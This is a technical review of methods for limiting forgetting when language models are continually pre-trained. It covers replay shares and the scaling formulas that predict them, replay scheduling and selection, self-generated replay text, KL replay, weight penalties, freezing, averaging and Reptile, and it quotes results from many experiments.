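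For 20 billion tokens, the smallest model could take 29.8 percent new text and the larger ones 34.9, 41.4 and 47.8 percent, so the replay share fell from about 70 to 52 percent as models grew. The smallest model could take 36.7 percent when the new text was academic papers, which already made up about a tenth of its original training data.

Predicted losses for untried mixtures were within 0.05 percent of the measured ones. The critical ratios come from the fitted curves, and the experiments only give bounds on them. At one-third new text, for example, the smallest model failed the test and the other three passed. The method has to be refitted for every model size, whereas the formula from Que's group can extrapolate from small models to larger ones.

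#### Why the two answers differ

The formula from Que's group recommends 8 percent replay and the one from Gu's group more than 50 percent, largely because they use different criteria. Que's group limits the final loss and accepts a model that is still getting worse at old text. Gu's group requires the loss to rise less and to recover within the token budget. The models, fields and learning rates also differed.

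Neither limit uses the retraining baseline. In Ibrahim's German update, the loss would exceed both limits at every replay share in the table, even 50 percent, because the Pile loss started at 2.17. The retrained model would exceed them too. At 10 billion weights, the English update with 5 percent replay raised the loss on old text by 0.04 nats, which is within both limits. A developer has to decide how much damage is acceptable before either formula is useful.

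The formulas also differ for very long runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that the critical ratio approaches 100 percent new text as the budget grows without limit, so even a tiny replay share would be enough in a long enough run. In Que and colleagues' formula, the scarcity term does not depend on $D$, so a longer run does not make up for a shortage of old text. The German run without replay fits the second formula better, because its Pile loss rose most of the way to that of a model trained only on German. However, that formula also predicts that the old loss at zero replay does not depend on the length of the run, whereas forgetting in real runs grows with training.

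Both groups kept the learning rate schedule fixed, so a developer who changes it should fit the formula again. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, instead fixed the mixture at 82 percent general text, 9 percent mathematics and 9 percent code, and predicted the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text in each step). For a model with 8 billion weights and an update of 55 billion tokens, the predicted learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ gave a higher benchmark average (51.3) than $3\times10^{-5}$ (51.0) or $5\times10^{-4}$ (47.6). Their method does not predict a replay share.

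#### Larger models

Published tests of the two mixture formulas appear to cover only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gu's largest model had 3.1 billion. Que's group tested a 7-billion-parameter model on only one mixture, 20 percent general text and the rest code, and the prediction was accurate.

Thede and colleagues tried fixed shares on larger models, with German updates of about 12 billion tokens. In a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, 32 percent replay cut forgetting from 0.437 to 0.130 nats, while the German loss hardly changed (1.812 without replay, 1.818 with it). In a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, forgetting fell from 0.483 to 0.027 nats and the German loss improved slightly. The Qwen result probably overstates the benefit of replay, because the old text was a stand-in for Qwen's unpublished corpus. These runs do not test either formula, and they are imperfect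 evidence about the effect of model size, since the Nemotron model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token. They do show that a model can forget a lot at this scale, and that using about a third of the token budget for replay may not bring forgetting below 0.05 nats.

### When replay improves the new task

In Ibrahim's experiments, more replay made the model slightly worse at the new text, as expected when old tokens displace new ones. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that more replay made models better at the new text when that text was scarce. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, which the models saw repeatedly. Every run used 4 billion training tokens in total, and each token of replay replaced one from the first phase, so the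 amount of new text stayed the same.

A suitable replay share lowered the loss on the new text in all three fields. Ordinary training would need an estimated 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new text to reach the same loss, with the smallest gain for code. The replayed passages were general web text that the model had not already read. The benefit persisted in models up to four times larger.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for why replay helps. The first is that the loss jumps during the first few steps on new text. Replay makes the change of text less abrupt and also makes the second phase longer, which gives the model more time to recover. They call this hypothesis "relatively vague". The second is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of a small sample. They illustrated it with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. With fewer new data points than dimensions,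 the fit followed the noise and did worse than random guessing, and adding old points reduced the error. Penalizing large weights worked even better, but the equivalent in language models, weight decay, hardly helped, so the explanation is incomplete.

The benefit of replay depended on the new text being rare in the original training. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the new code into the first phase, replay stopped helping and sometimes hurt. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up about 0.035 percent of Common Crawl. Replaying general English text improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 percent. But the runs with replay took more steps, so longer training could explain part of the gain.

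Que's group had seen a similar effect with 5 billion tokens of music data. When they held that amount fixed and varied the amount of old text, loss on music was lowest at 27 percent replay, as their formula had predicted. The measured losses fluctuate between neighbouring mixtures, so the best share is only approximate.

The opposite findings are therefore compatible. With 200 billion German tokens and a fixed budget, replayed text takes the place of new text. With a few million tokens, it usually takes the place of another pass over the same documents, and can be the better use of training time. Developers adding a small language are much closer to the second situation.

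### Where a single share falls short

Replaying a fixed share of old text protects some kinds of knowledge too much and others too little. Thede's group measured how much a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights forgot in each category of old text during a German update, with and without replay. Replay reduced forgetting in every category but left most of the differences between them. Categories that differed by 0.10 nats of forgetting without replay still differed by about 0.093 at a replay share of 17 percent and 0.078 at 32 percent. To protect the most vulnerable categories, a developer would have to raise the whole share and use tokens on material such as mathematics textbooks, which the model was retaining well anyway. The amount of replay needed also changes during training, since a model has forgotten nothing at the first step, so some methods adjust replay during the run.

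*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10 percent replay preserved a substantial part of a model's old factual knowledge. At the same share, a replay set that covered more facts led to noticeably less forgetting.

With repeated updates, the amount of old text keeps growing. If every update has 100 billion tokens and the developer replays 5 billion from each earlier corpus, the first update has 95 billion new tokens, the tenth has 50 billion, and the twentieth has none. If the developer instead keeps the total replay share at 5 percent, the tenth update replays only half a billion tokens from each of the ten earlier corpora. Overlap between corpora reduces this problem, and the 113 monthly updates in *TiC-LM* worked well with half of each update given to old months.

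Continual pre-training is harder when the language changes at each stage. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 99-million-parameter model trained on English, then French, then German. Its final English loss fell from 4.70 without replay to 4.03 with 25 percent replay and 3.60 with 50 percent. German loss, however, was lowest with 25 percent replay, at 2.27, compared with 2.60 without replay and 2.36 with 50 percent.

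The replay share also controls two things at once, namely how much old text the model reads and how strongly that text affects each step. A developer can separate them by multiplying the loss on old tokens by a weight $w$. Under plain gradient descent, old text then has the influence of a share of

$$\frac{r\,w}{r\,w+1-r}$$

If replayed text makes up 5 percent of the tokens ($r$) and has a loss weight of 4 ($w$), it accounts for 17 percent of the total loss weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested loss weighting on models with 1.5 billion weights, using seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the MMLU score rose from 31.40 to 32.27. Each figure comes from one run, and all the models were trained from scratch, so the experiment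 did not test updates to an existing model. With replay, a higher weight would increase the influence of the old passages on training, but it would not help the model retain facts that those passages leave out.

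## Choosing which old text to replay, and replay without the original corpus

Once a developer has decided how much old text to replay, the simplest method is to pick passages at random, but the model forgets some passages much faster than others. Two recent methods try to identify during training which passages need repeating. Both need old text to choose from, so teams without the original corpus must use text from another corpus or have the model generate it.

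### Giving each passage a review date

Atreya and colleagues adapted SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for scheduling flashcard reviews, into a method called spaced repetition training. It stores four numbers for every passage, old or new: an ease factor $E$, a count $n$ of successful reviews in a row, an interval $I$ measured in training steps, and the step at which the next review is due. A passage starts with $E = 2.5$, $n = 0$ and $I = 1$. At each step the program fills 20 percent of the batch with old passages that are due and the rest with new ones that are due.

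Before each weight update, the program computes the model's perplexity on every passage in the batch and converts it into a recall score $q$. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, one of 5,000 or more earns a 0, and three thresholds in between separate the other scores. The ease factor then changes:

$$E \leftarrow \max\big(1.3,\; E + 0.1 - (5-q)\,(0.08 + 0.02\,(5-q))\big)$$

If $q$ is below 3, the program treats the passage as forgotten, resets $n$ to 0 and schedules a review at the next step. Otherwise it increases $n$ by one. The interval is 1 step after the first success and 6 steps after the second. After that, each interval is the previous one times $E$, rounded up.

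Here is an invented passage that gets a place in the batch as soon as it is due:

| Review | Step | Score $q$ | New $E$ | New $n$ | Interval | Next due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 2.7 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 2.7 | 3 | 17 | 34 |

If the model's perplexity on the passage had risen enough by step 34 to give a score of 2, $E$ would drop to 2.38 and the passage would return at step 35.

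Atreya's group tested the method on Wikipedia articles and program code from before and after a cutoff date. These are the percentages of Wikipedia questions that the models answered correctly:

| | TinyLlama, old facts | TinyLlama, new facts | Llama-3.2-3B, old facts | Llama-3.2-3B, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 13.1 | 50.2 | about 40 |
| No replay | 11.7 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
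| Random replay, 20% | 25.2 | 13.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Spaced repetition, 20% | 49.0 | about 20 | 51.6 | about 42 |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. All of TinyLlama's scores on new facts in the table are below that, and so were its scores on the code questions after every kind of update. Only its scores on old facts could show an effect. When the researchers varied the replay share, accuracy on old facts was 49.6 percent at a share of 20 percent but between 20 and 28 percent at the other six shares, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent. A model trained on 95 percent old text should not forget more than one trained on 20 percent, so the 49.6 percent may come from a lucky run.

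The runs also look too short for the schedule to matter. The Wikipedia training sets hold 31,729 old and 31,729 new passages, probably about 25 million tokens each, hundreds of times smaller than the smallest web update by Öncel's group. At the paper's listed batch size of 512, one pass over the new passages takes about 77 steps and has room for fewer than 8,000 old ones. At least three-quarters of the old passages would never be replayed, and hardly any would reach a third review. Nearly all would be due for review at every step, so the program would in effect choose at random.

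The thresholds raise a similar doubt. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a loss of 3.9 nats, but a competent model's loss on ordinary English is nearer 2, so most passages would get the top score even after some forgetting.

The Llama results are more believable because the scores are well above chance, but the evidence for scheduling is still thin. Spaced repetition beat random replay by 5.4 points on old facts, which is less than two standard deviations if the two scores vary independently. Its lead was far larger on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The model scored 77.6 percent before the update, 76.7 after spaced repetition, 38.8 after no replay and 6.8 after random replay. Random replay caused no comparable drop in the experiments by Ibrahim's group or Thede's, so something else probably went wrong in that run, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of spaced repetition.

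The method is cheap, at least. Training took 3.5 percent longer than with random replay and 14.7 percent longer than with none.

Counting time in steps is also questionable when the learning rate changes during a run. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead schedule replay by the total size of the weight updates. They report less forgetting on three continual-learning benchmarks, with models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights.

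### Letting old and new text compete

Perplexity alone cannot separate a passage that the model has forgotten from one that was always hard to predict. A list of serial numbers has a high perplexity in any model, while a mathematics proof can become much harder for the model and still look easy. Replay on Demand, the method of Thede and colleagues, therefore compares the model's current loss on each passage with a reference loss:

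$$\rho_{\text{new}}(x) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x), \qquad \rho_{\text{old}}(x) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the average loss per token of the model with weights $\theta$ on passage $x$, and $\theta_t$ is the model at step $t$ of the update. For old text, the reference is the starting model $\theta_0$, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. For new text, the reference is $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the starting model trained on the new text without replay until it stopped improving, so the score estimates how much the model still has to learn from the passage. This copy forgets much of the old text, but that doesn't matter because the method uses the copy only to score new text.

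At each step, the program draws twice as many candidates as the batch can hold, half old and half new. It scores them all and trains on the half with the highest scores. Take four invented candidates for two places in the batch:

| Candidate | Loss now | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: German news report | 2.10 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| New: German parts list | 4.00 | 3.95 | 0.05 |
| Old: English web page | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
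| Old: mathematics textbook | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The program picks the news report and the web page. If it chose by current loss alone, it would pick the parts list first, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

The scores, rather than a preset ratio, determine the share of old text in each batch. At the first step the model is identical to $\theta_0$, so every old passage scores zero and new text fills almost the whole batch. As the model learns the new text and forgets the old, old passages take up more of the batch, reaching 19 to 32 percent by the end of the runs.

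Thede's group compared the method with fixed replay shares at an equal number of training tokens, about 12 billion per run. The forgetting column is the rise in loss on held-out general text, and the last column is the average drop in accuracy over four groups of benchmarks:

| Model and new text | Replay | Loss on new text | Forgetting (nats) | Benchmark drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 10%, fixed | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
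| | 20%, fixed | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 21%, on demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 17%, fixed | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | 32%, fixed | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | 24%, on demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 17%, fixed | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | 16%, on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, German | 17%, fixed | 1.863 | 0.036 | 9.0 |
| | 18%, on demand | 1.859 | 0.028 | 10.7 |

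The paper highlights the legal result, in which forgetting fell 43 percent, from 0.125 to 0.071 nats, with no loss of adaptation. But that compares a fixed replay share of 10 percent with the 21 percent that Replay on Demand used. Against a fixed share of 20 percent, the reduction is only 13 percent, and the loss on new text is practically the same. The German result for Nemotron is stronger, because a fixed mixture needed a larger replay share to forget as little as Replay on Demand did, and it learned German less well. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

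Replay on Demand's advantage comes partly from how it divides replay among kinds of old text. Fixed replay left most of the differences between these categories in place, but Replay on Demand reduced a 0.10-nat gap between two of them to 0.039 nats. It sampled the most vulnerable web text at up to 2.1 times its share of the old corpus, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share. The benefit was much smaller when the researchers fixed the replay share and used the scores only to choose passages within it.

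The results for Qwen are less encouraging. In both German runs, the method gave a lower loss on old text than fixed replay but worse benchmark scores, with most of the gap in reasoning and mathematics. The replayed text came from Nvidia's Nemotron corpus, a substitute for Qwen's original training data, and the loss on it is a poor measure of what Qwen has forgotten.

#### What the scores cost

Matching the runs on training tokens leaves out much of the computation Replay on Demand uses. Scoring takes only a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions without computing weight updates. A full training step takes roughly three times as much computation per token, so scoring two candidates for every passage trained on adds about two-thirds of a run. The reference model needs its own training run, as long as the main one, and computing the reference losses takes one forward pass over both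 corpora, which adds another quarter to two-fifths of a run. An update with Replay on Demand therefore takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, which a developer could instead use to try three fixed replay shares and keep the best.

A smaller model can do much of the selection. When a 4-billion-weight Qwen model served as the reference for a 9-billion-weight one, the results were about as good as with a full-size reference. Thede's group also recorded the batches that a small model selected and trained a larger model on them in the same order. With batches from the 12-billion-weight Nemotron, a 30-billion-weight one forgot 0.076 nats, compared with 0.130 for fixed replay at 32 percent. When a 35-billion-weight Qwen model used batches from the 4-billion-weight one, the two methods practically tied (0.024 and 0.027). Fixed replay did slightly better on benchmarks in both cases.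 A developer with a large model and an open corpus has some reason to try recorded batches, because the extra computation is done on the smaller model.

The method also treats a nat of loss on old text and a nat of loss on new text as equally important. A developer who cares more about one would have to multiply its scores by a weight, which the researchers have not tried.

### Replay without the original corpus

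A team without the original corpus can look for similar text. Kotha and Liang recommend approximating the data from the model's previous training stage. For a base model, this usually means using a public web collection, as in the Qwen experiments. A more systematic approach uses the model's weights to choose the text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) searches a large corpus for a subset whose effect on training resembles that of the hidden data, and reports that models trained on the subset sometimes came close to the original model's performance. However, the paper approximates fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pre-training corpus.

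The alternative is to have the model write its own replay text. A base model is trained to imitate its corpus, so passages sampled from it should resemble that corpus, with roughly the same mix of text. Before the update, the developer saves a frozen copy of the model, prompts it with only the start-of-document token, and lets it write. *Forgetting in Language Models* tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Although the model was instruction-tuned, it produced ordinary documents, such as the start of a medical paper, a piece about Cinderella and a Python program.

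Teams can also combine sources. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training Nemotron 3 Super on both a subset of that model's published post-training data and new text that the unmodified model wrote.

### Matching predictions or training on the words

Replayed text can enter the training loss in two ways. The usual next-token loss treats the replayed passage like any other text and raises the probability of each word in it. The alternative uses the passage only as a set of positions at which to compare the updated model with its frozen copy, and penalises any difference between their predictions, measured by the KL divergence. In both cases the total loss is

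$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{r}}\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{r}}$ sets how strongly the replay term counts.

Suppose that at some position the frozen copy gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the updated model gives it $q_t$. Let $s_t$ be how often $t$ actually comes next there in the replayed text. The average gradients of the two losses with respect to the token's score are

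$$\text{next-token: } \; q_t - s_t, \qquad \text{KL: } \; q_t - p_t$$

At the start of the update, the model's next-token distribution $q_t$ equals the old model's $p_t$, so the KL gradient is zero on any text. The next-token loss has zero gradient on average only if the replayed text's own distribution $s_t$ also equals $p_t$. Text from another corpus doesn't meet this condition, so the next-token loss immediately pulls the model towards that corpus's distribution. On text the old model generated, $s_t = p_t$ and the two losses have the same gradient on average.

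Even on text the model generated itself, the next-token loss gives a noisier gradient than the KL loss. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.2, and the sampled passage contains "Lyon". The next-token loss then pushes the score of "Lyon" up with a gradient of magnitude 0.8 and the score of "Paris" down with 0.7, although the model has forgotten nothing. These pushes cancel out only over many samples. The KL loss uses all the probabilities at once, so its gradient is zero until the model's predictions change.

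The KL loss requires keeping the frozen copy in memory and running it on each replayed passage. In most of the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models*, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so by the same rule of thumb, replay adds about a third to the computation.

*Forgetting in Language Models* first compared the losses on mathematics. It pre-trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematical web pages until its held-out loss began to rise. Without replay, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of its earlier training. It forgot least with the KL loss and $\lambda_{\text{r}} = 10$, and replaying text the model had written itself worked as well as replaying the real pre-training text. The next-token loss was only slightly worse.

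The choice of loss mattered much more when the replayed text came from elsewhere. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. They replayed either text that Llama had written or OLMo 3's open pre-training text. Under the KL loss, replaying either one almost eliminated forgetting. Under the next-token loss, replaying the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

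In the Qwen experiments, however, next-token training on substitute text reduced forgetting substantially, with benchmark drops of about 5 points instead of 11 for the 9-billion-weight model on German. This is probably in part because Qwen already predicted the Nemotron text nearly as well as Nemotron did (a loss of 1.02 nats compared with 0.90), so training on it moved the model less from its starting point. The Llama model had also been through instruction tuning, which moves a model away from any plain web text. A developer who has to use substitute text can first check the starting model's loss on it, and a high loss is a reason to prefer KL.

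### What self-written text leaves out

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, tested self-written text independently. They trained OLMo-1B, whose original corpus is open, on mathematics questions with worked answers, using the next-token loss for replay. The old-task average covers common sense, general knowledge and reasoning:

| Text added to the mathematics | Amount, relative to the mathematics | Old-task average | GSM8K |
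|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Real pre-training text | 100% | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| The old model's answers to the same questions | 100% | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Text written from an empty prompt | 100% | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Text written from an empty prompt | 50% | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Text written from an empty prompt | 10% | 27.6 | 28.4 |

Text generated by the model itself worked better than the real corpus, and a small amount was enough. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real web text is too noisy, which fits the argument about gradient noise. Their sampling also excluded the least likely tokens at each position, which together make up the last 5 percent of the probability. This made the text cleaner but less varied, because it removed rare material. The old model's answers did poorly because many were wrong and contradicted the answers the model was supposed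 to learn.

The average score on old tasks is a coarse measure of what the model retains, and text the model generates itself is most likely to miss rare facts. Suppose an update replays 1.2 billion tokens of this text, split into 1.2 million passages of 1,000 tokens. If the model would mention a certain fact once in 10 million passages, the replay text has about an 11 percent chance of containing it. If the model generated Basque as often as it appears in Common Crawl, only about 400 passages would be in Basque.

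*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The model could then complete about 95 percent of their details, judged by the first token of each answer. Training continued on 20,000 new people, with replay text written by the old model making up half the mixture. When the old model wrote this text from a special marker alone, the model got only 21 percent of the old details right after the continued training.

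The same group did better by prompting the old model with pieces of the new text. Its method, STOC, picks the words in each new passage to which the model pays most attention, on the theory that they carry the most specific information, and has the old model continue from them. In this experiment, the share of old details that the model got right rose to 56 percent, compared with 19 percent for randomly chosen pieces. STOC presumably works because it brings up old facts that share words with the new ones, which are the facts that the update disturbs most. Bansal and Sanghavi's failure with prompts from the new data does not contradict this, since their prompts were complete questions to which the new data gave different answers.

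The difference was smaller on real text. After training on 1 billion tokens of legal documents without replay, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights scored 22 to 24 percent on the non-legal parts of MMLU, which is no better than guessing. Replaying text generated from a marker raised the scores to about 39 percent, and STOC raised them to 40 and 42 percent. All these runs trained on the text itself, so matching the old model's predictions might have preserved more.

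Repeated updates are harder, because a fact the model has lost cannot appear in the text it writes for the next update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained a model on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn. Before each new set, the previous version of the model wrote 300 replay sequences and supplied its full predictions for them. Two of their three collections hold 10,000 facts, so if each sequence contained one fact, 300 sequences could cover at most about 3 percent of the earlier facts by the last round. After 100 rounds, the model retained 1.2 percent of the answers on average with plain training, and no more than 8.1 percent with any single method, including self-written replay. Combining the replay with penalties on changes to the model's weights and predictions, and with small separate updates merged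 into the weights after each set, raised retention to 34.9 percent.

These studies support self-written replay for a single, modest update to a small model. The mathematics experiment used 10 million new tokens and the legal one 1 billion. The largest model, an 8-billion-weight reasoning model that Bansal and Sanghavi trained on 32,000 medical examples, kept its mathematical ability and improved at medicine. The controlled experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* also had an advantage that released models lack, because each training corpus had its own opening marker, which signaled what kind of text to write. None of these experiments resembles a 12-billion-token German update, where a 20 percent replay share would require the model to write 2.4 billion tokens. Self-written text also does not help a model that has run out of capacity.

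## Methods that limit changes to the weights

Some methods protect old abilities by restricting how the weights can change. They penalise changes to the weights, let only some weights change, or move the weights partway back to their original values after training. Many need no old text, so they appeal to teams that have none.

### Penalties on movement

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a charge to the loss for moving weights that matter to the old text:

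$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ is the weight's importance, usually estimated as its average squared gradient on old text. Changing a weight with large gradients on that text strongly affects the old predictions.

Suppose training on the new text alone would move a weight from 0 to 1, and the new loss has curvature $h$ around 1. With the penalty, the weight settles at $h/(h+cF_i)$. If $h$ and $c$ are both 1, a weight with importance $F_i = 4$ moves to 0.2, while one with importance 0.01 moves to about 0.99.

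Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. The penalty is the KL divergence between the previous checkpoint's predictions and the current model's. KL replay uses the same penalty, but the classic version of LwF computes it on the new text.

Li and colleagues tried both methods on their 3-billion-weight model over 113 monthly updates, with 440 billion tokens in total. Lower scores are better:

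| Method | Backward score (earlier months) | In-distribution score (current month) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Autoregressive schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half of each update replayed | 0.007 | 0.007 |

LwF had no measurable effect, probably because the penalty was too weak. The researchers tuned it on only the first ten months, when a model has little to forget, which favours a weak penalty. EWC cut backward regret by a third, but the autoregressive schedule cut it by about as much, learned the current month better and needed no extra memory. Replay beat EWC on both backward regret and learning the current month. With only 220 billion tokens, however, EWC learned the current month better than replay (0.032 against 0.042, where lower is better) but had two and a half times the backward regret (0.061 against 0.024).

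Both penalties also require extra copies of the model and extra computation, which the comparison did not count. Each month's penalty measured the distance from the previous month's model, so small permitted changes could add up over 113 updates.

Han and colleagues tested a wider range of strengths when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning of Korean |
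|---|---|---|
| Equal penalty on all weights, strength 10 | 11% | −1% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, strength 30 | 29% | −4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, strength 100 | 64% | −15% |
| Penalty on changed predictions, strength 0.1 | 97% | −95% |
| First six layers frozen | −3% | −11% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12% | −27% |

None of these matched raising $\epsilon$ for the output layer, which removed 70 percent of the forgetting at no cost to learning.

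The prediction penalty blocked nearly all learning, which is odd at a strength of 0.1. If the program had averaged both losses over tokens, training would have pushed the model's predictions toward a mix of ten parts new text to one part old predictions, and the model should have learned almost everything. The penalty probably counted for far more than its nominal strength, perhaps because the program summed it over tokens. Neither this experiment nor the one from Li's group tested a moderate LwF penalty.

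Han's group left out elastic weight consolidation (EWC) because estimating how important each weight is requires old text. A team that has old text can replay it instead, which weakens the case for EWC in practice.

### Why a penalty is weaker than replay

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* gives a theoretical explanation for these results. It analyses a one-layer Transformer in which a table records how strongly each token, such as a surname, supports each possible answer. Training only on new text moves the table's values towards the answer frequencies in that text, whatever the values were before.

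A penalty slows changes to the table. Old knowledge about a token survives only if all of its table entries are important, and the researchers argue that this does not happen when a model stores many facts in a limited number of weights. They conclude that a penalty changes how fast a model forgets but not its final state.

Replay changes the end point itself. If a share $\alpha$ of the training text is new, the target for each token becomes

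$$P = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{new}}$$

where each $P$ gives the frequencies of the answers that go with the token. With 20 percent replay, a fifth of the probability stays with the old answers however long training continues.

The conclusion about penalties is stronger than the mathematics supports. In the example with one weight, the penalty changed the value at which the weight settled, and the paper's equation contains a term with this effect. The argument is that this term is too small to matter when most weights have low importance.

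The paper's experiment fits that argument. A 160-million-weight Pythia model trained with EWC on invented biographies forgot more slowly at first but ended in the same state as without EWC, and too strong a penalty damaged its knowledge further. Slower forgetting can still be useful in a shorter run, as the Korean results show, although the model also learns less.

### Freezing, adding and averaging weights

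A developer can also hold some layers fixed. The same theory paper froze the first six of the Pythia model's twelve layers and mixed in replay text that the old model had written. With 10 percent replay, the partly frozen model got the first token right for 45 percent of the old details, compared with 22 percent for full training. Both got it right for 94 percent of the new details. Across three kinds of replay text and four replay shares, freezing always reduced forgetting, but it also slightly reduced learning. In 11 of the 12 settings, the partly frozen model reproduced fewer of the new details in full, by up to 9 points.

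Freezing the first six layers of Qwen during the Korean update did not have the benefit it had with the biographies. The biographies of new people looked much like the old ones, so the model could already process them and only had to store new associations. Korean probably requires changes in the early layers too, and freezing them does not reduce the drift of the output embeddings.

Developers can also freeze the whole original model and train only new layers, or new expert modules that handle particular kinds of text. If the new layers initially add nothing to the internal state, the model's predictions are the same as before when training begins. Removing the new layers restores the original model exactly.

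Adding new layers while freezing the old weights can still change the model's predictions for old text, because the new layers process that text too. Preventing this requires a router that sends old text around the new layers. Each addition also makes the model larger and slower to run. In 2021 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues used expert modules for different domains, and in 2023 Wuyang Chen and colleagues added experts as new corpora arrived. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* does not test such designs, on the grounds that their benefits are largely separate from those of replay.

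Averaging happens after training. The developer takes a point on the straight line between the old weights and the new:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + a\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the loss on the old data is lowest at the old weights, the loss on the new data is lowest at the new weights, and both are parabolas along the line between them. An average that puts weight $a$ on the new weights then keeps $a^2$ of the forgetting and $1-(1-a)^2$ of the learning. Halfway along, that is a quarter of the forgetting and three-quarters of the learning, a much better tradeoff than at either end.

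This approximation may not hold for large updates. Han's group found that averaging still gave up some learning for better retention, although performance declined more gradually than when they edited selected embeddings after training. They suggest that averaging shrinks both the drift and the changes that compensate for it.

### Gradient alignment

Meta-experience replay combines replay with repeated averaging during training. Every $k$ batches, an algorithm called Reptile moves the weights most of the way back to where they were $k$ batches earlier:

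$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-k} + \varepsilon\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-k})$$

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* used $k=500$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the model kept a tenth of each 500-batch move. Up to a constant factor, Reptile approximately minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L(B_i) - \beta\sum_{j<i} g_i^{\top} g_j\Big]$$

where $L(B_i)$ is the loss on batch $i$, $g_i$ is its gradient and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The second term rewards weights at which the gradients of different batches point the same way. Since a training step harms old text when the old and new gradients oppose each other, aligned gradients should mean less forgetting. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, so it may be loose over 500 batches.

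The researchers trained Llama-style models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. These are the losses of the largest model:

| Method | English, right after English | English, at the end | Average of three languages, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Reptile only | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
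| 25% replay and Reptile | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

Adding Reptile lowered the final average at every replay share. On three English benchmarks, average accuracy was 69.3 percent without replay, 75.5 percent with 25 percent replay, and 76.8 percent with both 25 percent replay and Reptile. A model trained on all three languages at once scored 76.0 percent.

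Reptile added about three arithmetic operations per weight every 500 batches. Ordinary training takes roughly six per weight for every token, so each Reptile update takes about as much computation as training on half a token. Reptile also needs a copy of the earlier weights, which can be stored outside the processor's memory.

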